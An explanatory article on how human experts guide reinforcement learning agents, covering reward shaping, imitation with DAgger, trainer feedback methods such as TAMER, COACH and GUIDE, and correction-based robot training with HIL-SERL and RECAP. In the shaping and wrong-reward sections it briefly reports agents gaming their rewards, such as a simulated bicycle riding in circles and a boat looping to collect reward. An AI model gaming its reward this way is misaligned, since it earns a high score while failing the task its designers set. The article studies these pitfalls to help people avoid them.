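# Human experts as guides for reinforcement learning agents in complex real-world settings

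## How a learning agent works and where an expert can guide it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The method is attractive because nobody has to show the agent the right answer, but the agent usually needs a lot of practice. A domain expert, a person with trained skill or professional knowledge of the task, such as a pilot, a control engineer or a doctor, often already knows much of what the agent would learn from that practice.

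### The parts of the problem

Take a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make a useful chemical. The state $s_t$ is what the agent can observe at step $t$: temperatures, say, and the ingredients in the vat. The action $a_t$ is what it sets next, such as the heating or the stirring speed. The vat then moves to a new state:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The next state depends on the present state, the action and some chance. The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training consists of changing it:

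$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

So for every state the policy gives each possible action a probability. The reward is a single number per step, here perhaps the grams of chemical produced in the last minute:

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$$

The agent's aim is the discounted return, a running total in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma$ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker route is slightly better. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent would maximize only the next reward.

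Last comes the action-value function:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines $Q(s,a)$ as the average return an agent would get if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and followed its policy from then on. An agent that knew the exact $Q$ of the best policy could act optimally by picking the highest-valued action in every state, but in practice it has to estimate $Q$ from experience. A common method, Q-learning, moves the estimate for an action a little towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Information about a distant reward therefore spreads backwards through the task by roughly one step per visit.

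### Why practice alone is slow

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices in a row, each between two options. One sequence earns a reward of 1, and any wrong choice ends the attempt with 0. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability $1/2^{20}$, about once in a million attempts. Until it first succeeds, it cannot learn from its rewards which choices were right, because an attempt that fails at the nineteenth choice earns the same 0 as one that fails at the first.

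If an expert makes the first 15 choices and leaves the agent the last five, random trial succeeds once in $2^5 = 32$ attempts on average. Once the agent has learned those five, the expert can hand over five choices earlier, and repeat this until the agent does the whole task. If the agent keeps what it has learned, this takes about 128 attempts on average. Feedback of "right" or "wrong" after every choice would be faster still. With two options, "wrong" means the other one is right, so the agent could fail at most 20 times.

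This arithmetic gives a generous estimate of how much an expert helps. Real tasks often have several good routes, and the expert may not know the best one. A million attempts in a fast simulator may also cost less than an afternoon of a surgeon's time. Expert help is valuable when attempts are scarce, which is why researchers are interested in sample efficiency, or how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance.

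Large observations make learning even harder. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi (2024), in *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments*, point out that an agent with a camera must learn what to look at as well as what to do. In one remedy they describe, people highlight the parts of the image that matter while also marking the agent's behaviour as good or bad.

### Six ways for expertise to enter

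| Way in | What the expert does | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the task and reward | Decides what the agent observes, what it can do and what counts as success | The problem itself, before training starts |
| Demonstration | Performs the task while a system records it | Examples of states with the expert's action in each |
| Evaluative feedback | Watches the agent and signals good or bad | A verdict, with no hint of what to do instead |
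| Correction (also intervention or takeover) | Takes over from the agent for part of an attempt | Better actions in situations the agent got itself into |
| Comparison, label or rubric | Picks the better of two outputs, classifies one, or writes criteria with points | A reward that engineers build from these judgements |
| Review of finished behaviour | Examines what the trained agent does and accepts or rejects it | Nothing directly: it goes into use or back to design |

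These require quite different abilities. Matthew Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, notes that a pilot can demonstrate flying a plane, while a layperson can say which of two flights looked better. Comparing takes less skill but provides less information. A choice between two outputs holds at most one bit, whereas a single demonstration of the 20-choice task holds all 20.

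*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback partly by what the person intends. In its example, the owner of a household robot can evaluate ("I did not like the way you cleaned that"), instruct ("use a different cleaner") or describe ("wooden surfaces like this always need a special cleaner"). Description applies most broadly, since it covers tables the robot has never encountered, but somebody has to translate it into a form the agent can learn from. Rubrics, such as those doctors write for medical language models, are descriptions that have been assigned points.

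Some systems ask the trainer for feedback, and others let the trainer decide when to give it. Metz and colleagues observe that in the second kind, silence may mean agreement, so engineers have to decide how to count it. The meaning of "good" can also depend on how skilled the agent already is.

The review in the last row is sometimes an ethical review, in which qualified people examine whether an agent's aims, risks and behaviour are acceptable. It can happen before or during use, and the reviewers can send a project back to the first row.

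### Reward shaping

An expert who cannot perform a task may still know what progress looks like. Reward shaping turns that knowledge into intermediate rewards. The agent trains on $R + F$, where $R$ is the task's own reward and $F$ is the intermediate reward, but its developers still evaluate it on $R$ alone (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

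Extra reward meant to guide an agent can teach it the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for heading towards the goal. The agent learned to ride in circles because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and received no penalty while heading away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to charge for the way back. The expert gives every state a potential $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how good it is to be there, for instance how near the goal is. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

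$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a sufficiently better state pays and slipping back costs. Over an attempt of $T$ steps the terms in the middle cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every final state has potential zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is fixed before the agent acts. Every policy's total reward therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and the agent no longer gains anything by riding in circles.

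In the 20-choice task, let the potential be $k/20$ after $k$ right choices and zero once the attempt ends, with $\gamma = 1$. Each right choice before the last earns an immediate extra reward of 0.05, and a wrong choice subtracts all the extra reward collected so far. The extra rewards sum to zero over every attempt, successful or not, but they give the agent feedback from the first choice.

The expert's estimate does not have to be correct. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that any potential preserves the ranking of policies, provided it is zero at the end of the episode. However, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that sample efficiency varies with the potential chosen. A 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora, which Bahrpeyma recounts, helps explain why. For an agent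 that keeps its $Q$ values in a table, shaping with $\Phi$ is equivalent to using $\Phi$ as the agent's first guess at $Q$ and then training as usual. A good estimate from the expert therefore reduces the practice the agent needs, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one.

Experts may want to revise that opinion as the agent improves. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* treats this as safe, citing a proof from 2012. Bahrpeyma's narrower reading of the same proof is more convincing. The terms cancel only if each move combines the potential that applied when the agent left one state with the potential that applied when it arrived at the next. Many systems reuse stored experience, and the guarantee fails if they update only one of these two potentials. The proof also does not establish whether a neural network will learn well from a reward that keeps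 changing.

### Why a copy of an expert drifts

Imitation learning does not use a reward. Engineers record an expert's demonstrations and train a policy to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state. But the recordings contain only situations that experts get into. For example, if a driver always stays on the road, the recordings contain no examples of getting back onto it.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how an imitating agent's mistakes can compound. If the agent errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters, it can average as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. The chance of at least one mistake is about $T\epsilon$, and a single mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where the agent errs at every remaining step. With 1,000 decisions and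 an error rate of one in 10,000, the agent would average 0.1 mistakes if they stayed isolated, but could average 100 in the worst case.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's actions on the agent's own path:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy runs, mistakes included, and the system records the states it reaches.
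3. The expert supplies the action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Engineers add the new examples to all the old ones, retrain, and go back to step 2.

Ross and colleagues tried this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that a kart can fall off. A human expert supplied the steering, one lap (about 1,000 examples) per round. Plain imitation did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were nearly identical and showed no recoveries from mistakes. With an earlier iterative method, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds, and after 15 it never did. The gain came from where the expert's answers were collected.

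They also tested how quickly the expert should hand over control. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and its share of control shrank each round. When that share halved each round, Mario travelled 3,030 units per stage on average, compared with 2,980 when the planner withdrew after the first round. Learning was considerably slower when the share fell by only a tenth each round.

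DAgger guarantees that mistakes grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$ only if the expert could recover from any single mistake with limited further loss. This condition matters outside games, because the advantage can disappear where one mistake is irreparable. The game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, but a real car can't be reset this way, which is one reason to have the expert take over before a fall.

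### Wrong rewards and the people who choose them

None of this helps if the task's own reward is wrong. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for $R$ even when $R$ poorly describes what people wanted. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces could do so and still lose the game. Taylor mentions a boat that got stuck in a loop collecting reward and never learned to complete its task. Because a faulty reward can still produce a high score, somebody who knows the task has to watch what the agent does. Metz and colleagues add that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem.

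Taylor, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argues that reinforcement learning always has humans in the loop. People pick the problem, define the states, actions and reward, make the choices that learning requires, decide whether to deploy the result, and maintain it afterwards. Direct help with learning is additional to these five phases. Taylor's table of who is useful when lists subject experts in four of its six columns and laypeople in one. David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising reward is enough to produce most of the abilities of intelligence, and Taylor objects that the reward has to come from somewhere.

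The argument is hard to dispute as a point about who sets the task, though one premise is dated. Taylor wrote in 2023 that a human must define the reward function, but Bahrpeyma's review covers systems in which language models write reward code and revise it based on training results. Even in those systems, people choose the goal used to judge the code. The argument is much weaker as a point about training, because the fact that a person chose the reward does not show that an hour of demonstrations or corrections is worth an expert's time. Taylor cites research in which such help sped up learning significantly, but he also assumes willing helpers and leaves out games, where an agent can easily make many attempts.

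He recommends case studies, since no set of benchmark tasks is likely to represent the variety of real projects. Answering the same four questions for each case makes them comparable. Who was the expert, and what did they know that the engineers did not? How did the guidance and the agent change during training? What improved, compared with the same agent without guidance? Who checked that the behaviour was acceptable, and could they have stopped it?

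## Experiments on how trainers change their feedback as the agent learns

In experiments, human trainers tend to judge an agent against its usual behaviour, so their feedback on the same action changes as the agent improves. Designers must assume something about what a person's "good" and "bad" mean before an agent can learn from them. These experiments contradict the simplest assumption, which is that the same action in the same situation always earns the same signal.

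### TAMER and the fixed signal

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a method for training an agent with two keys on a keyboard, one for approval and one for disapproval. The agent gets no reward from the task itself. It builds a model $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's signal for action $a$ in state $s$, and then takes the action with the highest prediction:

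$$a_t = \arg\max_a \hat H(s_t, a)$$

Whenever the trainer presses a key, the program adjusts the model in proportion to the error $h - \hat H(s,a)$, the difference between the trainer's signal and the model's prediction. When the trainer presses nothing, the model doesn't change, because the trainer may have stopped watching or may be satisfied. The agent also doesn't add up future signals, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before judging it.

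Nine people each did two practice runs and then trained an agent to play Tetris. By the third game, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game. The closest comparable method needed around 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and showed no progress in the first hundred. In this experiment, human feedback made early learning faster but led to much lower final performance. Most trainers stopped by the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

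The model $\hat H$ takes only the state and the action as inputs, so it cannot represent how good the agent currently is. If a trainer praises a clumsy move early on and punishes the same move later, the model can only average the two signals or fit the latest one. Knox and Stone called the trainer's signal "a moving target" and guessed that trainers raise their standards. They chose a learning method that keeps updating, but they did not test the guess.

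### The dog that got better or worse

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether trainers change their feedback as the agent learns in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. After each step, they gave feedback by moving a slider between −50 and 50, labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

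The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance, so it did not respond to participants' feedback. Each participant watched three attempts. The first two varied between participants, but the third was always the same safe detour, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest route. The researchers also told participants beforehand whether their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good". They then compared the feedback participants gave on the first step of the third attempt.

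| Condition | First two attempts | Third attempt | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Straight through the green squares | Safe detour | +9.8 | +24 |
| Steady | Safe detour | Safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Worsening | Shortest safe route | Safe detour | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers who had seen the agent do worse praised the same step that the others punished. Feedback in the improving condition differed clearly from feedback in each of the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. Tiredness could explain the finding from earlier studies that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but it can't easily explain a change from praise to punishment.

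MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part, and the result rests on one step of one simple task. Participants also varied a lot, since a mean of 9.8 alongside a median of 24 is only possible if some people punished the improving dog too. Still, the result is enough to reject the assumption that feedback depends on the action alone.

### Feedback as an estimate of advantage

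MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that a trainer's signal is closer to an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the action's value, as before, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average value of the agent's actions in state $s$, weighted by how often it takes each one.

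Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 10 and 2, and picks the better one 10 percent of the time. Its usual behaviour is worth $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$, so the better action has an advantage of $10 - 2.8 = 7.2$ and the worse action has an advantage of $2 - 2.8 = -0.8$. After some training, the agent picks the better action 90 percent of the time. Its usual behaviour is now worth 9.2, so the advantages fall to 0.8 and −7.2. If a trainer's feedback follows the advantage, the trainer will now praise the better action less and criticise the worse one more, even though the actions are worth the same as before.

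The advantage of a third action, worth 5, would change sign as the agent learned. It would be about +3 while the agent almost always took the action worth 2, and about −5 once the agent almost always took the action worth 10. The dog's detour was a middling action of this kind.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, uses the feedback to change the policy directly:

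$$\Delta\theta_t = \alpha_t\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\frac{f_{t+1}}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, $\alpha_t$ is the size of the update, and $f_{t+1}$ is the trainer's feedback. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi$ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy that way, negative feedback moves it the opposite way, and zero leaves it unchanged. Dividing by $\pi$ stops actions from getting extra weight just because the agent takes them more often.

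The steady dog received the lowest mean feedback, which does not match the advantage formula exactly. Under the formula, a steady dog that repeats its usual behaviour should earn about zero, and a worsening dog should earn the harshest feedback. Perhaps participants were annoyed that the steady dog had ignored them twice, or were comparing its route with the best one.

A trainer using COACH can be strict, lenient or increasingly demanding, as long as the standard in any given state is the same for every action. The mathematics behind COACH allows feedback of the form $Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)$, where $v(s)$ is that standard. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so anything added equally to every action's feedback cancels out on average.

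MacGlashan and colleagues showed that with such feedback the basic rule converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three types of feedback, including advantage. They proposed a variant that learns in episodes and proved that it converges for all three.

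### How praise can undo training

A wrong assumption about feedback can make an agent perform worse. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using TAMER, they gave the robot many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and they also taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

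TAMER had learned to predict a large signal for staying. A single reward was smaller than this prediction, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying until it fell below the estimate for driving. A trainer whose praise naturally fades would run into this problem regularly. With COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three but failed on the two that required combining earlier lessons, such as going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew which kinds of feedback COACH could exploit.

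In simulation, MacGlashan and colleagues ran TAMER, COACH and ordinary Q-learning 99 times each on a small grid, with three kinds of computer-generated feedback. When the feedback was an advantage, COACH did best, and 29 percent of TAMER runs never improved in 100 attempts. When each correct action always earned the same signal, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When the only feedback was the task's own sparse reward, Q-learning did best. The best algorithm therefore depends on the kind of feedback the trainer gives, and the dog experiment suggests that people often give feedback that resembles an advantage.

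### GUIDE: fifty trainers and a stand-in

Most early studies used fewer than ten trainers, often including the system's own designers. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, recruited 50 adults with no training in the algorithm or the tasks. Participants rated the agent continuously on a scale from −1 to 1 by moving a mouse over a window. They trained agents on three games: bowling, finding treasure in a partly hidden maze, and one-on-one hide-and-seek with the agent as the seeker.

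GUIDE adds the person's rating to the game's own reward at every step. This is risky in general, because an agent can learn to go in circles to collect high ratings, as the bicycle agent did to collect shaping rewards. The two maze games happen to avoid this problem because each step subtracts 1 point and the best rating adds 1 point, so wandering earns at most 0 points, while finding the target earns 10.

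While the person is rating, a neural network learns to predict the ratings from the state and action. When the person leaves, training continues with the network's predicted ratings. After ten minutes of human guidance and a further period of automated guidance, GUIDE agents in the maze games reached a success rate up to 30 percent higher than the same learning algorithm without a trainer. They also matched that algorithm's performance in half the training time. In bowling, where the agent gets a score after every roll, guidance made little difference.

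Not everyone who volunteered to give feedback was equally good at it. Before the experiment, participants took six short cognitive tests, and the 15 with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. The strongest predictors were two tests of picturing how shapes rotate and fit together. Participants with fast reflexes tended to get better results in hide-and-seek, probably because late feedback gets applied to the wrong action when the game moves quickly. These are correlations in three video games, so they are of little help in choosing, for example, a doctor to train a medical agent.

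The model that replaces the trainer also relies again on TAMER's assumption, since it predicts a rating from the state and action alone. Once the trainer has left, no one can update the standard behind those ratings.

### Ratings that contradict each other

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the data from those 50 trainers and found that the same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different times. They attribute this to trainers rewarding exploration at first and later expecting the agent to head for the goal. The inconsistent ratings alone can't establish this, since a distracted trainer would produce them too.

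Their remedy provides better evidence. They assumed that a person's standard stays constant for about five seconds, or ten consecutive ratings, and turned each window into 45 comparisons between pairs of clips. Ratings that differed by less than 5 percent of the scale counted as ties. They trained the stand-in on these comparisons instead of the raw numbers. When they removed the five-second limit, performance dropped. If the ratings had merely been noisy, there would be less reason for comparisons within a short window to work better than comparisons across the whole session.

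This method beat GUIDE in all three games with the 15 best-scoring trainers, but fell slightly below it in the treasure game with all 50. Ji and Chen then let the 50 separate stand-ins vote on each comparison, which removed most of the difference between good and bad trainers. In both maze games, the vote also beat an expert-designed reward formula based on distance and explored area. This is a notable result for lay feedback, though the comparison was with a fixed formula, not with an expert watching the agent and responding to it.

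*CANDERE-COACH* (2024) addresses a different kind of inconsistency. It filters out mistaken feedback and still learns when up to 40 percent of it is wrong, provided it starts with a small set of correct examples. The paper leaves tests with human trainers and errors that depend on the situation to later work. Rising standards produce situation-dependent errors, because the errors accumulate on behaviour the agent has outgrown.

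A trainer's preferences can change during a task. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent that gets no feedback after acting will make mistakes in proportion to the length of the task, even if the person's preference changes only once. For example, suppose a task has 1,000 rounds and two possible actions, and the preferred action switches once at a random, unannounced time. The agent's best plan is to change its action halfway through, and it will still be wrong in about 250 rounds on average. If feedback after a mistake reveals the right action, the agent can adapt to each switch after one mistake. A model trained on old ratings to stand in for the trainer can't provide this information, which is a good reason to bring the expert back from time to time.

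The trainer's understanding of the agent can also become outdated. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) examines what happens when a second teacher instructs the learner while the first is away. When the first teacher returns, they waste effort on examples the learner has already absorbed. The paper proposes that the learner report what it now understands, and includes a study in which 101 people took turns with a simulated co-teacher. COACH does not provide such reports, so its trainers have to work out the agent's current policy by watching it.

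### Feedback that depends on the subtask

Feedback can also change because the task has progressed. Elguea-Aguinaco, Aguirre-Ortuzar and colleagues (2025), in *Novel automated interactive reinforcement learning framework with a constraint-based supervisor*, replaced the live trainer with a program that encodes human knowledge of the task as rules. They tested it on a simplified version of removing a refrigerator door seal, in which a robot working next to a human pulled a peg out of a slot.

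The program identifies the current subtask (wait, extract or place) and the situation, such as where the worker is standing, then applies the rules for that combination. The robot earns a reward for pulling the peg towards the worker when they are handling the part together, but a penalty for the same movement when they are working separately. The program can also correct the robot's movement by 1.5 centimetres if the robot has been drifting the wrong way.

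With both rewards and corrections, two of the three learning algorithms converged in about half as many steps as with rewards alone. One needed about 60,000 steps instead of 120,000, and the other about 40,000 instead of 80,000. Both versions used subtask-dependent rewards, so this comparison measures only the effect of the corrections. On a real robot arm, the best policy succeeded in about 92 percent of 480 attempts. Elguea-Aguinaco and colleagues did not compare the program with a live expert.

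The rules depend on the state of the job but not on the robot's skill. Learning with one algorithm became visibly noisier when corrections were turned on, and the researchers suspect that fixed-size corrections sometimes didn't fit the situation. They suggest having the program correct less as the robot learns, as operators of assembly robots can do by hand.

### Lay trainers and domain experts

Almost all the trainers in these experiments were laypeople. At least a quarter of those who used TAMER could not program. TAMER's second test used a simulated car that has to rock its way up a hill, and the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better. The dog's trainers were online workers, and GUIDE's were untrained adults. The exception was the TurtleBot's trainer, a co-author who was an expert on the algorithm. None of these studies tested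 someone with professional knowledge of a difficult task.

Domain experts probably also adjust their feedback as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that professional animal trainers learn to do this deliberately. They reward a rough approximation, stop rewarding it once the animal can do better, and save their strongest reactions for the largest changes. Similarly, a flying instructor would probably not praise every level turn as warmly as the first. But some professionals work to fixed standards. An examiner with a marking scheme, for example, is supposed to give the same answer the same mark regardless of who wrote it or when it is marked.

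Engineers therefore need to find out whether experts are judging the agent against its past performance or against a fixed standard. If an expert means "better than last week" and the system records "good", the error will be hard to spot, because each rating was reasonable when the expert gave it. Recording when each rating was made and which version of the agent it referred to takes almost no effort. Asking the expert to compare two attempts side by side takes more of their time, but engineers then don't have to guess what standard the expert had in mind.

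## Robots that learn assembly from an operator's corrections

Unlike a rating, a correction shows the agent what to do instead. Corrections suit assembly work, where practice is slow and a robot that moves at random will almost never push a memory card into its slot.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trained robot arms at the University of California, Berkeley, using an operator's corrections. The arms learned to fit parts to a computer motherboard, build an IKEA shelf, mount a piece of a car dashboard and stretch a timing belt over two pulleys. They also learned to flip an object in a pan and whip a single block out of a Jenga tower.

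### How HIL-SERL trains a robot

Each task goes through the same steps:

1. Engineers choose the cameras and crop the images to the part of the scene that matters.
2. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. Engineers use them to train a success detector.
3. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the whole task.
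4. The robot practises on the real parts and learns as it goes. The detector gives it a positive reward for completing the task and zero otherwise.
5. The operator watches, and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or heads into a state it can't get out of. This can happen several times in one attempt.
6. Training continues until the robot succeeds reliably on its own.

The operator's knowledge enters in steps 2, 3 and 5. Luo and colleagues did not use reward shaping, which they considered slow to design and too specific to each task, so training depended heavily on the detector. The detector was typically right more than 95 percent of the time, but accepting half-inserted cards would teach the robot to half-insert them, so the researchers collected extra examples where it made mistakes. For tasks involving contact, a separate controller underneath the policy kept the arm's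 movements safe, because the policy starts out trying random actions.

### Two stores of experience

HIL-SERL records each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and keeps these records in two stores. The demonstration store starts with the 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the practice store starts empty. During training, the operator's corrections go into both stores, while the robot's own steps go only into the practice store. For every update, the learning program draws half its examples from each store.

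Luo and colleagues report that this made training more efficient. The reason may be that the program draws a correction more often when it is also in the demonstration store. Suppose the demonstration store holds 2,500 steps and the practice store has grown to 25,000. Since each store supplies half the examples, the program draws any given step in the demonstration store ten times as often as one in the practice store. If a correction were stored only with the practice data, the program would draw it less and less often as the robot's own attempts accumulated. The copy in the practice store keeps the record of training complete.

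The program updates its estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each recorded step much as Q-learning does, except that it assumes the current policy will choose the next action. It then changes the policy to favour actions with higher $Q$. It makes both updates in the same way whether the robot or the operator chose $a$. If the operator's correction was clumsy and the robot later finds a better movement, the better movement gets the higher value, whereas DAgger would keep training the policy to copy the clumsy one.

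### From long takeovers to none

At the start of training, the operator takes over often and for long stretches to show the robot how to finish the task from many different positions. As the policy improves, short corrections are enough. By the end, the share of steps under human control falls to zero. Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when the operator corrected specific mistakes and otherwise let it explore.

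They also warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success. These make the agent's value estimates too high, especially early on, and can make training unstable. Suppose the robot keeps arriving at the slot with the card tilted, a position from which it would succeed alone one time in ten. If the operator takes over and finishes the job every time, the stores contain many records of that position followed by success, and none of the failures the robot would have had on its own.

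$Q$ is supposed to measure what happens when the agent continues by itself, so the correct value is about 0.1, ignoring the discount. But the robot has tried very few of its own actions from that position, so the network extrapolates their value from the operator's successful ones, and the estimate drifts towards 1. The inflated value then spreads backwards to the movements that tilted the card, so training does little to discourage them.

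Luo and colleagues themselves used long takeovers at the start, so the problem is continuing to use them after that. An operator who straightens the card and then hands back control lets the robot test whether it can do the rest.

### What the corrections contributed

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of 12 tasks, and in all ten attempts at building the whole shelf. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took six. After 100 straight successes, a task's true failure rate could still be about 3 percent, which would matter on a production line.

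The main comparison was with HG-DAgger, a form of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over. It had the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections, but used the corrections for imitation. Its success rate averaged 49.7 percent, ranging from 2 percent for the timing belt to 95 percent for clipping a cable into place. That average includes Jenga whipping and object flipping, for which the imitation policies learned from demonstrations alone. Excluding those two tasks raises the average to 54.2 percent, which does not change the conclusion.

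HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation. A policy trained by imitation copies the operator's pace, including any hesitation. HIL-SERL discounts later rewards, so training keeps pushing the agent towards quicker finishes.

These comparisons show the value of reinforcement learning when both methods get corrections. To measure the value of the corrections themselves, Luo and colleagues removed parts of the human help on three tasks:

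| Task | No human help in training | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full HIL-SERL | Imitation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-card insertion | 0% | 48% | 100% | 29% |
| Dashboard assembly | 0% | 0% | 100% | 41% |
| Object flipping | 0% | 100% | 100% | 46% |

The dashboard result is the best evidence for corrections. Two arms have to grasp a part, lift it, turn it and line up several pins at once. Training on about ten times the usual number of demonstrations produced no successes in testing. Imitation with corrections succeeded in 41 percent of tests, so the corrections contained information that the demonstrations lacked. Reinforcement learning then turned that information into reliable behaviour.

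On object flipping, the robot needed some demonstrations to get started, but it learned the rest through practice, without corrections. More demonstrations did not help imitation, which succeeded 47 percent of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46 percent with 200. The experiment did not test corrections without demonstrations, so it can't show whether an operator could skip recording demonstrations.

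Luo and colleagues left out operator corrections for Jenga whipping because they considered them impractical and unsuitable for the task. The whip bends and moves very fast, so the stroke would be over before an operator could improve it. The robot started with 30 expert demonstrations and then learned from the results of its own strokes. After 1.25 hours of training, it reached a 100 percent success rate, compared with 8 percent for an imitation policy trained on 50 demonstrations.

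### RECAP: corrections for a general-purpose robot

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task, almost from scratch. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) built $\pi^*_{0.6}$ from a model that had already learned many tasks. That model, built by the company Physical Intelligence, is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as a request for an espresso, into arm movements. Its initial training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot.

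RECAP combines demonstrations, expert corrections and the robot's own attempts. After fine-tuning on demonstrations of the target task, the robot attempts the task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert operator watches and takes over when necessary. The robot loses 1 point at every step until it succeeds, and a failed attempt brings a large penalty. A second network learns to predict the total points still to come, $V(o_t)$, from what the robot observes at step $t$. In a successful attempt, that total is minus the number of steps left.

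RECAP then calculates the advantage of each action over the next $N$ steps:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the network predicts 300 more steps to fold a shirt, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. The advantage is $-50 - 230 + 300 = 20$, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot had instead crumpled the shirt and the prediction had risen to 320, the advantage would be $-50 - 320 + 300 = -70$.

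Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on all of them with the label as part of its input, so bad attempts remain useful as examples of what the negative label means. When the robot is deployed, the label is always positive, which steers the policy towards the kind of action that led to faster progress. Engineers can repeat the cycle of collecting data and retraining.

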